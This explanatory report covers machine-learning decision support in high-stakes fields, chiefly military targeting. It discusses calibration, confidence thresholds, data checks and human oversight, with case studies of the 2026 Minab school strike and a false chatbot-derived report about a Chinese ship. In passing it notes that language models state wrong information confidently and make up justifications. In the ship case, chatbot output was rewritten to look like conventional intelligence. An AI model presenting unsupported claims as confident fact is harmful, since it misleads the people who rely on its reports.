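# Machine-learning decision support in high-stakes operations: near-certain recommendations and human judgement

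## What decision support does and where the human stands

A decision support system is software that gives a person information, a prediction or a recommendation to help them make a decision. Doctors use it to read scans and set doses, pilots to keep clear of other aircraft, emergency dispatchers to choose which ambulance to send, and military staffs to find targets and plan operations. A simple, familiar example is a navigation app, which proposes a route that the driver can follow or ignore.

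Older systems apply rules that a programmer wrote. A tool that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed uses one formula and gives the same answer every time for the same inputs. Machine learning replaces the written rules with a model, a set of statistical patterns that a computer extracts from past examples. To recognise a missile, the model measures how closely a new object resembles the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that such models may do better on problems too complex for anyone to write rules for, but that users find it harder to predict what a model will do or to learn why it did it.

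Armed forces are adopting these tools quickly. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps made Maven, an AI-enabled battlefield management system, available to all of its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Maven had by then replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military used to analyse data, according to the AI chief cited in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Builders in medicine, aviation and the military often aim for recommendations that are almost always right and leave the final decision to a person.

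### Describing, predicting, recommending, acting

Systems differ in how much of a decision they take over. Some describe the current situation. Predictive systems estimate what nobody can observe directly, such as future events or an enemy's intentions. Others recommend a course of action in enough detail to carry out, including who does what, where, when and with which resources. Systems that carry out the choice themselves are no longer decision support.

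| | Medicine | Aviation | Military command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | Outlines a suspicious patch on a chest scan | Shows the position and height of nearby aircraft | Labels a vehicle in a drone image as an armoured fighting vehicle |
| Predicts | Estimates the chance that a patient will develop sepsis tonight | Warns a controller that two flight paths will pass too close | Estimates where a convoy is heading from its size, direction and speed |
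| Recommends | Proposes an insulin dose for a doctor to approve | Gives the pilot a "climb" instruction to avoid a collision | Proposes striking the vehicle with long-range artillery |
| Acts | Adjusts an insulin pump directly | Flies the avoiding climb through the autopilot | Selects a target and attacks it |

Recommending differs from predicting more than the table suggests. A prediction is a claim about the world, but a recommendation also depends on a view of what is worth achieving and what may be sacrificed for it, which someone had to build into the system. Even if the vehicle really is an enemy tank, artillery may be the wrong choice if there is a clinic across the road that is missing from the planning tool's map. Holland Michel argues that the more complex the task, the more such assumptions a system contains and the harder they are for a user to see.

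CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts of human behaviour, for which modellers lack both accurate models and direct observations. Predicting where two aircraft will be in thirty seconds is largely a matter of physics, while predicting what an enemy commander will do tonight depends on human behaviour. CSET warns that certainty about the second kind of question is an impossible goal. Anyone who promises near-certain recommendations therefore has to say which kind of forecast they depend on.

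Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, describe who otherwise does each kind of military work that AI can take on. Junior staff spot vehicles in images, trained analysts look for patterns in movements or communications, and senior analysts lay out scenarios and advise on what to do. Developers are now building tools for the senior analysts' kind of work, including one that Tucker (2026) reported on in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

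### In, on and out of the loop

A separate vocabulary, familiar from weapons policy, describes the person's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the US military's version. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

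The terms carry over easily to other fields. A human is in the loop when nothing happens until a person approves it, as when a doctor signs off a proposed dose. A patient who can override an automatic insulin pump is on the loop. An implanted defibrillator shocks a failing heart without anyone's approval, so the human is out of the loop. Decision support always has a human in the loop, at least formally.

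These terms describe an arrangement between operator and machine, and the same machine can work under more than one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can run an entire mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. The US definitions cover only weapons, so software that proposes plans to a commander has no clear place in them. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive that contains the definitions.

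People described as "in the loop" also differ in how well they can judge what they approve. The label covers an officer with four seconds and an "approve" button as well as one with a day, a staff and a second source of intelligence. Witnesses before the US Congress warned in September 2026 that human approval may not amount to control if AI keeps shortening the time in which anyone could intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had pointed out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of it. For example, an analyst who used to search images now judges a machine's search of them, and skill at the old job may not carry over to the new one.

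### One recommendation from sensor to outcome

In an example from the ICRC, a system predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery.

Decision support starts with raw data, such as drone video, a map and perhaps intercepted radio traffic. Fog can spoil the video, and an enemy can put out decoys. Sensors also cover some places better than others, so the data can be skewed before any software processes it. If a map misplaces a single civilian building, all the planning that relies on the map will be wrong too. Holland Michel calls this a cascading error, a small failure early in a chain that every later step inherits.

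The model then compares the vehicle with its training examples. CSET's first warning is that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from the ones they were trained on, a problem it calls context shift. A model trained on tanks in summer fields may do badly with tanks under snow. War makes this worse because the enemy has every reason to change its behaviour once it suspects which features the model relies on.

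The model calculates the 85% figure, and there is no guarantee that such predictions come true 85% of the time. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also present wrong information confidently and, as CSET notes, make up justifications for it.

The display can mislead even when every number is correct. In this example, the 85% is the system's confidence in its identification of the vehicle, but it appears beside the advice to fire, so a hurried reader may take it as the chance that firing is right. That chance could be much lower. Suppose the strike is right only if the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank, no civilians are close by, and no friendly troops have moved into the area, and the system would give the last two conditions 90% each. If errors in the three judgements are independent, the chance that all three conditions hold is 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 69%. Holland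 Michel is concerned about displays that combine several analyses into one output in this way. People used to take part at each step, but with a combined output they can only approve or reject the plan.

The person who makes that choice can also be wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking, either by accepting its output or by missing what it did not flag. The ICRC says over-trust is a particular risk when the output matches what the user already expected. For example, an officer who has been looking for tanks all morning might too readily accept a report of one.

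The last stage is the outcome, which may reveal little about whether the recommendation was right. If the officer rejects the recommendation, the vehicle drives away and nobody learns what it was. If the strike goes ahead, the wreckage may or may not settle the question. For decisions about going to war, the problem has no solution. Müller and colleagues compare AI advice on such decisions with secret codes. A code has failed if the enemy reads the message and acts on it, but nobody can show that advice to start a war was wrong, because nobody can observe the peace that might have followed from ignoring it. When outcomes stay hidden, errors are missing from the record engineers would use to estimate how often the system is right.

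### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

We need some exact terms to describe that estimate. In an invented example, engineers test a tank detector on 1,000 vehicles of known identity, 100 of which are enemy tanks.

| | Labelled "tank" | Labelled "not a tank" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, here (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5%. Sensitivity is the share of tanks that the system finds, 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of other vehicles that it does not label as tanks, 855 out of 900, or 95%.

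Accuracy alone can make a system look better than it is. Only 10% of the vehicles in this test were tanks (the base rate), so a program that labelled every vehicle "not a tank" would be 90% accurate but find no tanks. The low base rate also makes the real detector's "tank" labels less reliable. Although the detector was 94.5% accurate, 45 of the 135 vehicles it labelled as tanks, or a third, were something else.

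Confidence is the probability a system assigns to a particular output being correct. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the results. In a perfectly calibrated system, 99% of the outputs given 99% confidence are correct. Neither confidence nor calibration can be worked out from the counts in the table alone. If the detector gave each of its 1,000 labels 99.9% confidence, a user would expect one error, but the table contains 55, so the detector would be fairly accurate but badly calibrated. A much weaker detector that labelled only 600 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly would still be perfectly calibrated if it gave every label 60% confidence.

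A more accurate detector may be more dangerous to work with than a less accurate one. Users who see 99.9% confidence on the screen are tempted to stop checking, whereas at 60% they know to check everything. Engineers can often correct the stated confidence after training without changing the labels the detector assigns.

### What people hope the human will add

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow when the computers reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that under the protocol, officers were supposed to base the decision on the computer readouts. He instead rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and twenty-three minutes later nothing had landed.

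Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert are more instructive than the outcome. He thought a real first strike would be a barrage, not five missiles, and according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* he also doubted the satellite technology. Radar operators had registered no missiles. The strength of the alert also bothered him, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. People who ask for a human in the loop roughly have in mind someone who, like Petrov, knows things about the situation and the machine that the machine's output does not take into account, has a second source, and is willing to contradict the screen.

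This is a single case, though, and one favourable to human judgement. Petrov later put the odds at 50-50 and believed that the other officers on his team, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is also probably too strong. Several levels of command were above him, and Soviet plans at the time called for retaliation after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not after a satellite warning alone.

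The 1983 false alarm was also strange, and strange errors are easier to catch. Engineers tend to remove these errors first as they improve a system. At 95% accuracy, a thousand recommendations contain about 50 mistakes, enough to count and study, and to keep a reviewer alert. At 99.9%, they contain one on average, with a 37% chance of none. A test of a thousand recommendations with no errors would therefore be unsurprising at either 99.9% or 99.99% accuracy, although the first means ten times as many errors.

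Someone who checks twenty recommendations a day from a machine that is 99.9% accurate meets a wrong one about every fifty days, after roughly a thousand that deserved approval, and it will probably look plausible. The reviewer's contribution to safety depends on the catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. Suppose a weaker machine makes 50 errors per thousand recommendations and the reviewer stops 40, so that 10 get through. A better machine makes one error per thousand, but the reviewer, now out of practice, stops only a tenth of such errors, so on average 0.9 per thousand get through. The operation is about eleven times safer than before, but almost none of that safety comes from the reviewer. If managers still count the reviewer as a second safeguard, they are in practice relying on the machine alone, and its error rate has become very hard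 to measure.

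## Setting the confidence target

A confidence target is the success rate that recommendations must reach before people may use them in a given way. The right target depends on the harm from acting on a wrong recommendation and the benefit of acting on a right one. Builders tend to pick a round number such as 99% or 99.9%, which may be too strict or too lax.

### What a wrong action costs

Suppose a recommendation has probability p of being right. Compared with doing nothing, acting on it brings a benefit B if it is right and a harm C if it is wrong. Acting pays on average only if p × B is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

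p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong artillery strike would do 999 times as much harm as a right one would do good, the officer should fire only when the strike is more than 99.9% likely to be right. Other ratios give very different thresholds.

| Harm of acting wrongly, relative to the benefit of acting rightly | Act only above |
|---|---|
| 1/9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1/9 | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 90% |
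| 99 times | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

Requiring near-certainty is right only for decisions towards the bottom of the table. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains a 10% threshold as accepting nine false positives for every true one. A doctor might well accept those odds for an extra blood test, but not for an amputation. The benefit B also includes avoiding any harm that doing nothing would have caused. If untreated patients are likely to die, many will die when a doctor waits for 99.9% certainty before treating anyone.

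Often a third option is to find out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats without further tests, and in between the doctor tests. An officer unsure about a tank could similarly send a drone for a second look, though the vehicle might get away in the meantime.

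People have to supply B and C in the formula, and they may not agree on how many wrongly struck civilian vehicles would outweigh one destroyed tank. They can sometimes agree on a range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends judging a model by its average performance over only the thresholds that matter for the decision, for example 5% to 20%. Accepting that range means tolerating between four and nineteen false alarms for each true one.

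The threshold applies to each case, but builders usually state their target as an average. A system that is always right in nine-tenths of cases and right 90% of the time in the rest averages 99% accuracy. If an action requires 99% confidence, nobody should act on the system's recommendations in that last tenth. The system would be safer if it could recognise those cases and abstain.

### When the condition is rare

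Averages mislead even more when a system searches for something rare. Suppose a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 100,000 cases for a condition present in 1 case in 1,000. It would find 99 of the 100 cases with the condition, but it would also raise false alarms on 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be true.

Whether alarms that are right 9% of the time are worth acting on depends on how the benefit of treating a sick patient compares with the harm of treating a healthy one. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that acting on a model's alarms beats never acting only if the share of true alarms exceeds a threshold set by this comparison. If the benefit is 20 times the harm, the threshold is just under 5% and the alarms are worth acting on. If the benefit and harm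 are equal, the threshold rises to 50% and the alarms are not worth acting on.

For 99% of the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only one false alarm for its 99 true ones. With 99,900 healthy cases, that is a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than before. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since finding the one missed case would add only one true alarm.

London's police have achieved a very low false-alarm rate with live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and gave 10 false alerts. That is a rate of 0.0003%, which is close to an ordinary passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged. South West Londoner instead reported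 false alerts as a share of all alerts, which is the chance that an officer responding to an alert is approaching the wrong person. That share fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. For one deployment in Ilford in January 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 12 alerts from about 18,285 faces, all of them true. A system with 99% specificity, which wrongly flags 1% of people not on the watchlist, would have added roughly 180 false alerts.

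### What the percentage counts

An accuracy percentage also doesn't show the number of errors, which depends on how many recommendations the system makes. At 1,000 recommendations a day, 99% accuracy means ten errors a day, and even 99.99% means one every ten days. In DASH 2, one of a series of US Air Force experiments with AI planning tools, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War. At 99% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 60 bad ones. A commander carries out only a few solutions, so the number of bad ones among those few matters most.

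The word "correct" also needs a definition. A plan can be viable (the available forces could carry it out) without being the best one available, and even the best plan can turn out badly. In DASH 3, the Air Force scored plans on "viability and tactical validity". The best machine reached 97%, while people took about 19 minutes and reached 48% (the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance, and a viable plan might still lose more aircraft than necessary. Viability is not a trivial standard, though. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors, and a general quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) had said that a human would have to stay in the loop to ensure that all the plans were viable.

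The London police count an alert as true if it matches someone on the watchlist. Of the 12 true alerts in Ilford, seven led to an arrest and three to no action. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) quotes critics who objected that most of the people flagged over the year were not wanted for arrest. The watchlist also includes people whom the police are checking for breaches of court conditions, so an alert can be correct without giving grounds for arrest. The false-alert rate does not count wanted people whom the system fails to recognise, or show which groups are wrongly flagged. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were black. The police said that the imbalance was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Rare errors make it hard to assess whether a system treats groups equally, because ten cases are too few to settle the question.

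A low error rate per recommendation can still mean a high error rate per mission. If a mission depends on 100 recommendations, each 99% likely to be right and independent of the others, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. For a 99% chance that all 100 are right, each has to be about 99.99% likely to be right.

A confidence target can cover the machine alone or the machine and its reviewer together. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer stops nine of them. Only one error gets through, so a builder could claim 99.9% for the pair. But if the reviewer also rejects 1% of the 990 good recommendations, the pair makes about 11 mistakes, more than the machine would make alone. The reviewer is still worth having if approving a bad recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one. A target for the pair therefore has to count both wrongful approvals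 and wrongful rejections, and weight each by the harm it does.

### Targets already in use

Aviation and spaceflight have used numerical targets for decades. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator to aircraft makers, limits how often each kind of system failure may happen. A NASA handbook recommends the collision probability above which a satellite operator should take avoiding action.

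| Source | Situation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Minor failure: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| FAA | Major failure: much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| FAA | Hazardous failure: a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| FAA | Catastrophic failure: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |
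| NASA | Little debris expected, and too many close approaches to avoid them all | Act above 1 in 1,000 |
| NASA | Ordinary close approach | Act above 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA | Mission that wants extra caution | Act above 1 in 100,000 |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such faults. Because checking every hazard against a shared limit proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each a hundredth of the limit, or one per billion hours.

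The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it warns that the figures are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them is not enough. It also requires, for example, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Backups make the target attainable. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA accepts disciplined design and checking, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. It considers estimating the probability of crew error infeasible. Analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly if a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew. Builders who promise "aviation-grade" recommendations would therefore be using a number that aviation does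 not establish by counting software errors, and that may depend on a human response nobody has quantified.

Satellite operators face the opposite case, in which failing to act can do far more harm than acting unnecessarily. At a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, an average of 9,999 in every 10,000 manoeuvres would prove unnecessary, but manoeuvring still makes sense if a collision would do at least 9,999 times as much harm as a manoeuvre. *Collision avoidance*, from the German space agency DLR, notes that too many manoeuvres use up fuel and disrupt operations. NASA says the threshold should reflect both the operator's tolerance for risk and the number of close approaches the operator can handle, and that 1 in 10,000 has balanced safety against disruption well in the past. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (2020) observes that operators came to apply 1 in 10,000 by default, although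 the right value depends on factors such as the size of the approaching object and which satellite is at risk.

Analysts' time is limited. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) reports that a satellite in low orbit may receive hundreds of collision warnings a week, and that filters reduce these to about two that an analyst must assess. The analyst can wait for better tracking data, and most close approaches turn out to be harmless, but if the satellite does have to move, a later manoeuvre will have to be larger. Hejduk, Snow and Newman point out in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* that the estimated collision probability can create a false sense of safety when a satellite's position is very uncertain.

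An operator with a large fleet has reason to use a stricter threshold. If it ignored 200,000 close approaches, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of collision, it should expect ten collisions even though it followed the usual rule every time. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its Starlink satellites now manoeuvre when the chance of collision reaches 3 in 10 million. They made 207,152 manoeuvres in six months, or about 1,140 a day, far too many for analysts to deliberate over each.

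### One target or several

A single high target is practical because buyers can write it into a contract and use it to compare suppliers, and users have only one rule to remember. It also makes it harder for an organisation to get a tool approved by classifying a risky action as minor. Grading the target by severity requires someone to predict how bad an error would be, and that prediction can fail for the same reason as the recommendation. The planning tool with a clinic missing from its map, for example, would also underestimate the harm of the strike.

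A single confidence target will be wrong for many of the decisions it covers. A rule that 99.9% of recommendations must be correct would block sepsis warnings that are worth acting on even if only 10% of them are true, and it would allow one wrong strike in every thousand. Such a rule also doesn't account for how well people do without the tool. In DASH 3, 97% of the machine's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's, yet a 99.9% requirement would have ruled out the machine and left the work to people.

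Another reason to set different targets for different decisions is that an error does less harm if someone can undo it. A dispatcher can redirect an ambulance, but nobody can call back an artillery shell. Being able to undo an error helps only if someone notices it in time. A wrong blood type in a patient's record takes seconds to correct, but it may go unnoticed until a transfusion.

The case for graded targets is stronger, provided that people set the grades in advance by type of action, put doubtful cases in the stricter grade, and limit the total number of errors as well as the rate. An emergency service might accept 90% confidence for advice on which of two nearby ambulances to send, but require 99.9% for advice to send none. If the system advised sending none 1,000 times a day, it would still be wrong for about one caller a day at 99.9%, and the service would have to decide whether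 that was acceptable.

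## Checking the data before it is used

A model calculates its confidence as if its inputs were correct. Suppose a planning tool is right 99.9% of the time when its records are accurate, but 2% of the records are out of date in ways that make the recommendation wrong. The tool will then be right in 0.98 × 0.999, or 97.9%, of cases, while the screen still shows 99.9%. Even a perfect model could not exceed 98% with these records. To reach 99.9% overall, fewer than one record in a thousand can be wrong in a way that matters. The confidence figure also does not reveal errors in individual cases. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples, a diagnosis can be shown with 99.9% confidence and still describe the wrong patient.

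Engineers check data before a model uses it. When a check fails, the software can block the data, flag it for a person, or let it through with lower confidence. Blocking suits data that cannot be right, or data that would lead to an action nobody can undo. Flagging helps only if someone has the time and means to find out whether the data is right. Lowering the confidence makes sense if engineers know how much to lower it, for instance because they have measured how often records of a certain age turn out to be wrong.

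### Source, date and agreement

Each record should include its source, the date of the observation and the date someone last confirmed it. People can easily confuse the date of an observation with the date of a file. If an officer copies a 2013 satellite image into a new folder in 2026, the new file contains a 13-year-old picture.

How long a record stays usable depends on how quickly its subject changes. A vehicle's position may be useless after minutes and a blood-sugar reading after hours, whereas a building may keep the same use for decades. Even so, if 1% of the buildings on a list change use each year, a ten-year-old entry has a 9.6% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The software can lower its confidence to account for a record's age when the action is minor and reversible, but for a missile strike it should block use of the record until someone has confirmed it. Checking a record's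 age won't catch information that was wrong from the start, or a recent change such as a building that became a clinic last week, after the record was made last month.

A second source may catch such errors. If two sources are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 case in 400. But if the second source copied the first, the chance that both are wrong is still 1 in 20. A tool therefore has to trace reports to their origins and count those rather than the reports. Even separate sources can all be wrong if an enemy tries to deceive all of them, for example with a decoy tank that has the right shape and a heated engine.

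Averaging sources that disagree is often meaningless. If one hospital record lists a penicillin allergy and another lists none, no value in between is true. The tool should show the doctor both entries with their dates, and withhold any recommendation to give penicillin until someone resolves the conflict.

### Sensors and physical limits

Aircraft carry several copies of important sensors so computers can compare their readings. If two sensors disagree, one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With a third sensor, the computer can take the middle reading, so a single faulty sensor cannot pull the result far. If each sensor fails independently on 1 flight in 1,000, two or more of the three will fail on about 3 flights in a million.

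Sensors of the same design rarely fail independently, though, because ice or a maintenance mistake can affect all of them. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, all three sensors fail together on 1 flight in 10,000, which is more than thirty times the rate for independent failures. Voting can then make matters worse, because if two frozen sensors agree, the computer rejects the one that still works. Engineers reduce the risk by combining different kinds of measurement, such as height from satellite navigation as well as from air pressure. After losing one sensor of three, an aircraft can keep using the other two, with less confidence in their readings. If those two disagree, the system should stop using both and warn the pilots.

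Range tests check whether a value is physically possible. Software should block a ship's position reports if they are 300 km apart within an hour. It should also block a body temperature of 98.6 in a Celsius field, which is almost certainly a normal Fahrenheit reading.

A check that rejects only impossible values will miss wrong values that are possible. If a nurse enters a 70 kg patient's weight in pounds and types 154 into the kilogram field, the number is plausible for an adult, but any dose calculated from it will be 2.2 times too large. Comparing the entry with last month's weight would catch the mistake. The system should flag unlikely but possible values rather than block them, because a patient whose potassium level is far outside the normal range may be the one in most danger, and blocking the value could hide the emergency.

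### Inputs unlike the training data

Data can be genuine and recent and still unlike anything the model learned from, as with the tank under snow. To detect such inputs, engineers commonly turn each one into a list of numbers that describe its features, then measure how far it lies from the training examples relative to how widely those examples are spread. They choose the distance that triggers a flag by testing ordinary inputs. If they accept flags on 1% of these, a system that processes 10,000 ordinary images a day will raise about 100 needless flags. A larger distance leaves fewer needless flags to check but lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

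This check misses misleading inputs that resemble the training data. A good decoy is designed to look like a real tank, and a former barracks that now houses a school may still look like a barracks from above. When the check finds an unfamiliar input, the system should withhold its confidence figure and pass the case to a person, because the tests behind the figure did not cover such inputs.

### Tracing a language model's claims

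A language model can write a fluent statement that no document supports. Builders can guard against this by requiring the model to cite a specific passage for every claim. Ordinary software can confirm that the cited document exists and contains the quoted words, which catches invented sources. Someone then has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. A cargo list that includes industrial valves, for example, does not show what the buyer will use them for. A second language model can do some of this judging, but it may make the same mistake as the first. The tool should delete unsupported claims, and block the whole report if its main conclusion is unsupported.

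A claim traced to a document may still be wrong because the document is wrong, so the document's source and date need to be checked. Tracing also cannot reveal what the model left out. A summary might cite ten accurate passages and omit an eleventh that contradicts them.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A preliminary US military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Officers at Central Command, the headquarters overseeing the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that labelled the building as a military target.

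Counts of the dead differ. Iranian officials cited by The New York Times reported at least 175 deaths, most of them children. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A separate UN communication mentioned at least 168 deaths but did not present this as final.

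The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite images show that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the school later had three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* notes that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school also had a website and had been online for years. Comparing the target record with public sources would have exposed the conflict.

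At least one analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. Each target has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the responsible agency in this case was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

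The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area were already there, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. The military label was older than the imagery, and apparently nobody compared the two closely enough. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that the images and intelligence a targeting officer receives are only a starting point.

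The date check, by contrast, seems to have worked. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they describe warnings that people could override. The military also has an optional step, target vetting, for checking the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

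Staff could have done much of the checking before the war began. Buildings do not move, and a former defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been developing targets for a war with Iran for decades. This weakens an argument commanders could make, that a block on every stale record would have been unworkable because US forces hit 5,500 targets in the first twelve days and strikes on the first day benefit from surprise. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

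### Did AI contribute?

Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined the role of AI and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They blamed ordinary human error. A similar error occurred in 1999, before such tools existed. The CIA, working from outdated maps, gave the US military wrong targeting data, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

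Bloomberg later attributed a larger role to Maven, the battlefield management system. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

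Both accounts can be true. People left a false label in the database, and Maven may then have included it in a list that looked better checked than it was. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If 1% of the records behind them were wrong, about ten sites would be wrong. It is unclear whether staff would have checked the school's entry more carefully without Maven. The former defence official who spoke to The Washington Post cautioned against blaming Maven and expected that the building was already on an older target list.

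Little of the evidence that could settle this is public. Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, and that nobody had ordered the usual full review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the inquiry's findings.

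The military has since changed its checks. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also draw on more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes address the missing comparison between sources. However, Maven cannot correct the master databases, so a false entry may remain there after Maven has flagged it. The article also mentions no automatic block, and the commanders already had warnings in February.

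### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. As Schuler (2026) summarises their story in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a Special Operations Command analyst had queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the result in the usual format for intelligence reports.

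Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation. A closer reading of the report alone might not have helped, because its familiar format made it look like conventional intelligence. If the conclusion had been labelled as coming from a chatbot, and the label had been kept through the reformatting, someone might have checked sooner.

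CNN based its account on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the preparations to board. Schuler, The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* all relay CNN's account, so they do not independently confirm it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is that person's judgement of what China would have done.

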